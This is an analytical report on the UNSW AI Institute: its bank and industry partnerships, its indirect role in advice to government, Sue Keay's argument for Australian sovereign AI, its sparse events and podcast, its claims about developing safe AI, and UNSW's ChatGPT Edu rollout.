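In 2023 the bank Westpac put an initial $230,000 into the UNSW AI Fintech Hub, according to the trade news site FST. This was a modest sum, about two years' pay for the institute's project officer. The Engineering and Business faculties led the hub, which came under the institute. Amazon Web Services, the data company Databricks and two smaller firms, BrewAI and Cognitivo Consulting, also joined.

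The hub's first subjects were credit risk and the measurement of companies' carbon emissions. A credit risk model estimates how likely a borrower is to repay, using facts such as income and debts. It learns from past loans, which can introduce bias because a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If loan officers used to turn down reliable applicants from a certain suburb, the bank's records contain no evidence of the mistake, and the model may repeat it. Westpac's chief technology officer, David Walker, said the bank was holding back many AI applications until it was confident in them. He wanted the hub to help work out the necessary controls.

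The partnership with AMP followed in August 2025. Steele (2025) reported in *UNSW and AMP partner to accelerate responsible AI and innovation* that the two organisations planned to develop AI tools together, promote responsible use, give students experience at the company and train AMP's employees. They also intended to apply jointly for research grants. The plan covers two of the three services in the directory, research and training. AMP's chief executive, Alexis George, gave UNSW's emphasis on responsible AI as one reason for choosing it. But AMP had already developed a responsible AI framework with Macquarie University, also in Sydney, as UNSW (2025) acknowledged in a longer release.

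Both announcements are good evidence that the institute can attract large companies, but they came at the start of the work, so they reveal little about what those companies got. UNSW and AMP didn't publish a budget or name a first project.

The newest plan is an AI Centre of Excellence for start-ups. In December 2026 UNSW signed a letter of intent for the centre with Plug and Play, a Silicon Valley investor in young technology companies. The plan has four stages, and the institute would supply the research. The centre is still a proposal, because a letter of intent normally leaves the binding terms to a later contract.

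It makes sense for the institute to do the research, because it has hundreds of researchers, while Plug and Play has money and contacts. The investor also has a partnership with another Australian university, La Trobe in Melbourne, which announced it in March 2026. Elina Gorji of Plug and Play said then that the company was, for the first time, welcoming Australian start-ups to its accelerator, a short programme of training and introductions.

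### Advice to government

UNSW lists national policy among the institute's areas of work, but most of the advice on record came from people and groups connected with the institute rather than from the institute itself. In 2023 the federal government asked for views on a discussion paper about safe and responsible AI. The UNSW Allens Hub (2023), the affiliated group for law and technology, made a joint submission with a UNSW laboratory on regulation that Google helped to fund. They wrote that the institute was preparing its own submission on "some of the more technical issues". It's unclear whether the institute sent it.

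A technical submission would have been useful. If a company's hiring software rejects older applicants, lawyers can explain which discrimination laws apply, but a computer scientist can better judge whether a test could have revealed the problem before the company bought the software.

In 2024 the UNSW Allens Hub and UNSW's Disability Innovation Institute wrote to a Senate inquiry on AI; the AI institute was not a co-author. In their *Submission to Senate Select Committee on Adopting AI*, they argued that AI can help people with disabilities, particularly when those people take part in designing it. They warned senators against treating discrimination and disinformation as purely technological problems, and against copying flawed laws from abroad.

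The Allens Hub said its 2023 submission gave the researchers' own views and was "not an institutional position". That is normal for academics, and a network as large as the institute would struggle to agree on how to regulate AI. This may be why members such as Toby Walsh tend to advise government as individuals.

### Sue Keay's case for Australian AI

As the institute's director, Sue Keay has argued publicly that Australia needs AI capability of its own, in an oration in September 2025 and again in May 2026. In UNSW's *How artificial intelligence can best boost Australia's future living standards*, she starts with productivity, the amount a country produces for the work and resources it puts in. Wages and living standards depend on it. She says that most people can't work much harder than they do now, and that past gains came mainly from new technology. She expects the next gains to come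 from AI taking over repetitive work and filling jobs that employers can't find people for.

She gave an example of such a shortage in the podcast interview *Sue Keay on prioritizing experimentation, new governance styles, sovereign AI* (2025). The Great Barrier Reef is the size of Italy, and Australia doesn't have enough divers to do all the work of protecting it. Machines that surveyed the coral would do work that otherwise wouldn't get done, so they wouldn't take anyone's job.

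Australia buys most of its AI from American companies, which Keay says pay very little tax in Australia. She calls AI a potentially "extractive" industry, meaning one in which data and money flow out of the country and too little comes back. To prevent this, she recommends investing in Australian AI companies, which would pay tax at home, and keeping more control of Australian data so that the country can train models for its own needs. She warns that Australia could otherwise lose some of its sovereignty.

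The productivity argument supports using AI, but it doesn't show that Australia has to make it. Farmers became more productive with imported tractors. If a firm pays an American supplier $20 for software that saves it $100, $20 leaves the country and $80 stays. Spending public money on an Australian substitute could leave the country worse off if the substitute cost more or worked less well. Training the most advanced models is so expensive that this is a serious risk.

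OpenAI, which has an interest in the matter, promotes another approach. The company says that under its OpenAI for Australia programme it will work with local partners on "sovereign AI infrastructure", train Australians to use AI and support local AI businesses. Computers in Australia would make it easier to keep data in the country, but the models would still belong to an American company, which could raise its prices or withdraw a service.

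That dependence is a stronger reason than productivity to build some AI at home. Keay's point about data suggests that Australia could build specialised models where it has unusually good records or unusual needs, such as monitoring the reef. This would be cheaper and far less risky than building a general-purpose rival to ChatGPT, but she hasn't shown that it would bring in enough tax to replace what she thinks the country is losing.

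### Events, a podcast and newsletters

The institute held most of its listed public events in 2023. Its events page listed 39 past events from October 2022 to June 2024, with 12 in the last three months of 2022, 25 in 2023 and two in the first half of 2024. The page showed no upcoming events in September 2025, and neither did the institute's home page in March 2026.

Many of the events, such as a seminar series on automated vehicles and talks by visiting professors, were for specialists. Others suited a general audience, including "AI is not Magic", "AI and the Future of Health" and "Can AI Save Humanity?". In April 2023 there were also three days for school students in Years 10 and 11, who are mostly aged 15 to 17.

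The institute didn't necessarily organise every event on the list. In an earlier copy of the list, the UNSW AI Institute's *Events*, only six entries are labelled "UNSW.ai". But the label is missing from an International Women's Day event in March 2023, even though UNSW names the institute as an organiser, alongside the network Women in AI Australia and the university's Data Science Hub.

The institute's list of events is also incomplete. It omits a public event on campus on 27 October 2023, where Walsh appeared with Andrew Ng, an American computer scientist known for his online courses. UNSW Sydney had told people to register for it with a member of the institute's marketing staff. The institute may therefore have held events after June 2024 that it didn't list. Still, in early 2026 its website showed no events that an outsider could attend.

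Other parts of UNSW also hold public debates on AI. The Australian Human Rights Institute scheduled one, *Has AI and big tech opted out of human rights?*, for 16 September 2026 at the Art Gallery of New South Wales. Walsh was on the programme with Samantha Yorke, chief AI officer of the federal communications regulator.

The podcast has appeared even less often. As of April 2026, the UNSW AI Institute's *Surfing the datawave* (2023) had three episodes, totalling under two hours. The host, Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson, interviewed Victor Dominello about digital government during the covid pandemic, Walsh about his book *Faking It*, and Keay about robots and education. The institute released the first two episodes on 18 and 20 November 2023 and the third 19 months later, on 25 June 2025. The guests were the institute's two leaders and the minister who had welcomed its launch, so listeners heard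 little from its other researchers.

The institute doesn't seem to publish a newsletter, though it promises members updates. UNSW employees get its news through "AI Insider", a fortnightly feature that Vice-Chancellor Attila Brungs introduced in Inside UNSW's *New Green Fellowships program, a champion of responsible AI, ARC funding recipients* (2025). Each issue was to include one AI story from the faculties, the university's other divisions or the institute, along with news from UNSW IT. The first was about Walsh and his work on rules for military AI. Because the feature runs in a staff newsletter, it does little for the founders' aim of explaining AI to the public.

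### Does the institute develop safe AI?

UNSW says in the AI Directory that the institute "focuses on developing safe, ethical and human-centred AI". On the home page, UNSW calls itself a recognised world leader in developing AI as a safe and reliable technology, but does not say who recognises it.

Safe, ethical and human-centred are different qualities. A program that decides which hospital patients to treat first could be easy for nurses to use, and so human-centred, but unsafe because it missed heart attacks. It could also be accurate on average but unfair if most of the heart attacks it missed were in women.

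UNSW doesn't name a safety project that the institute has led, or a paper from one, in the directory entry or on the home page. Either would easily support the claim, and such a paper should be recognisable because full members are supposed to credit the institute in it.

The institute has promoted discussion of safe and responsible AI. In July 2023 its events list included a session on FUTURE-AI, an international set of guidelines for trustworthy AI in health care, and in June 2024 one called "Designing for Responsible AI". Responsible use was also among the goals of the Westpac and AMP partnerships. Some of the institute's researchers, including Walsh, work on safety directly. But Walsh would have his fellowship in trustworthy AI without the institute, and hosting a talk about guidelines doesn't require writing them or building a system that follows them. UNSW's claim is accurate for some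 of the institute's members, but UNSW hasn't shown that the institute itself develops safe AI.

### ChatGPT for 80,000 people

UNSW's largest AI project for its own students and staff seems to have gone ahead without the institute. In September 2026 the university and OpenAI announced that more than 80,000 people at UNSW would get ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities. OpenAI called it its largest ChatGPT deployment in education in the Asia-Pacific region (Lagonsin, 2026, *OpenAI & UNSW Sydney launch ChatGPT Edu for 80,000*). Courses will cover the basics of generative AI and how to use Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Students will also be able to work on AI projects with industry, in fields such as health and defence.

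The university had built up to this over nearly two years. In December 2024 it became the first university in the region to agree to use ChatGPT Edu, according to *UNSW Sydney signs landmark agreement with OpenAI* (Holman, 2024). About 800 staff and a small number of students then took part in a ten-month trial. In September 2025 UNSW bought 10,000 licences, enough for all permanent and fixed-term staff, according to *UNSW Sydney inks Australia's biggest ChatGPT Edu deal with OpenAI* (Templeton and Holman, 2025).

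UNSW Sydney reported that 98% of the trial's participants wanted to keep their access. In one course, 115 students exchanged more than 41,000 messages with the software in ten weeks, or about five a day each. Some teachers used it to create characters for role-play, such as a virtual chief executive. These results don't show whether students learned more with the software.

The Business School led the trial. Its dean, Paul Andon, who is also the university's executive lead for AI, spoke for UNSW when it announced the 2026 agreement. Lagonsin didn't mention the institute. Institute members who worked in the Business School at the time, such as Mary-Anne Williams, may have helped informally, but there is no sign that the institute negotiated the agreement or runs the service.

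UNSW now relies on an American supplier for the kind of tool that Keay would like Australia to make. OpenAI's *Australian universities are creating AI-native graduates* also lists the University of Sydney, La Trobe and Adelaide University as partners. With no Australian equivalent ready, UNSW could realistically only have chosen another foreign product or left students to find their own. The agreement also provides for research on how AI affects learning and society. That research would suit the institute well, but Lagonsin didn't report which part of the university would do it.
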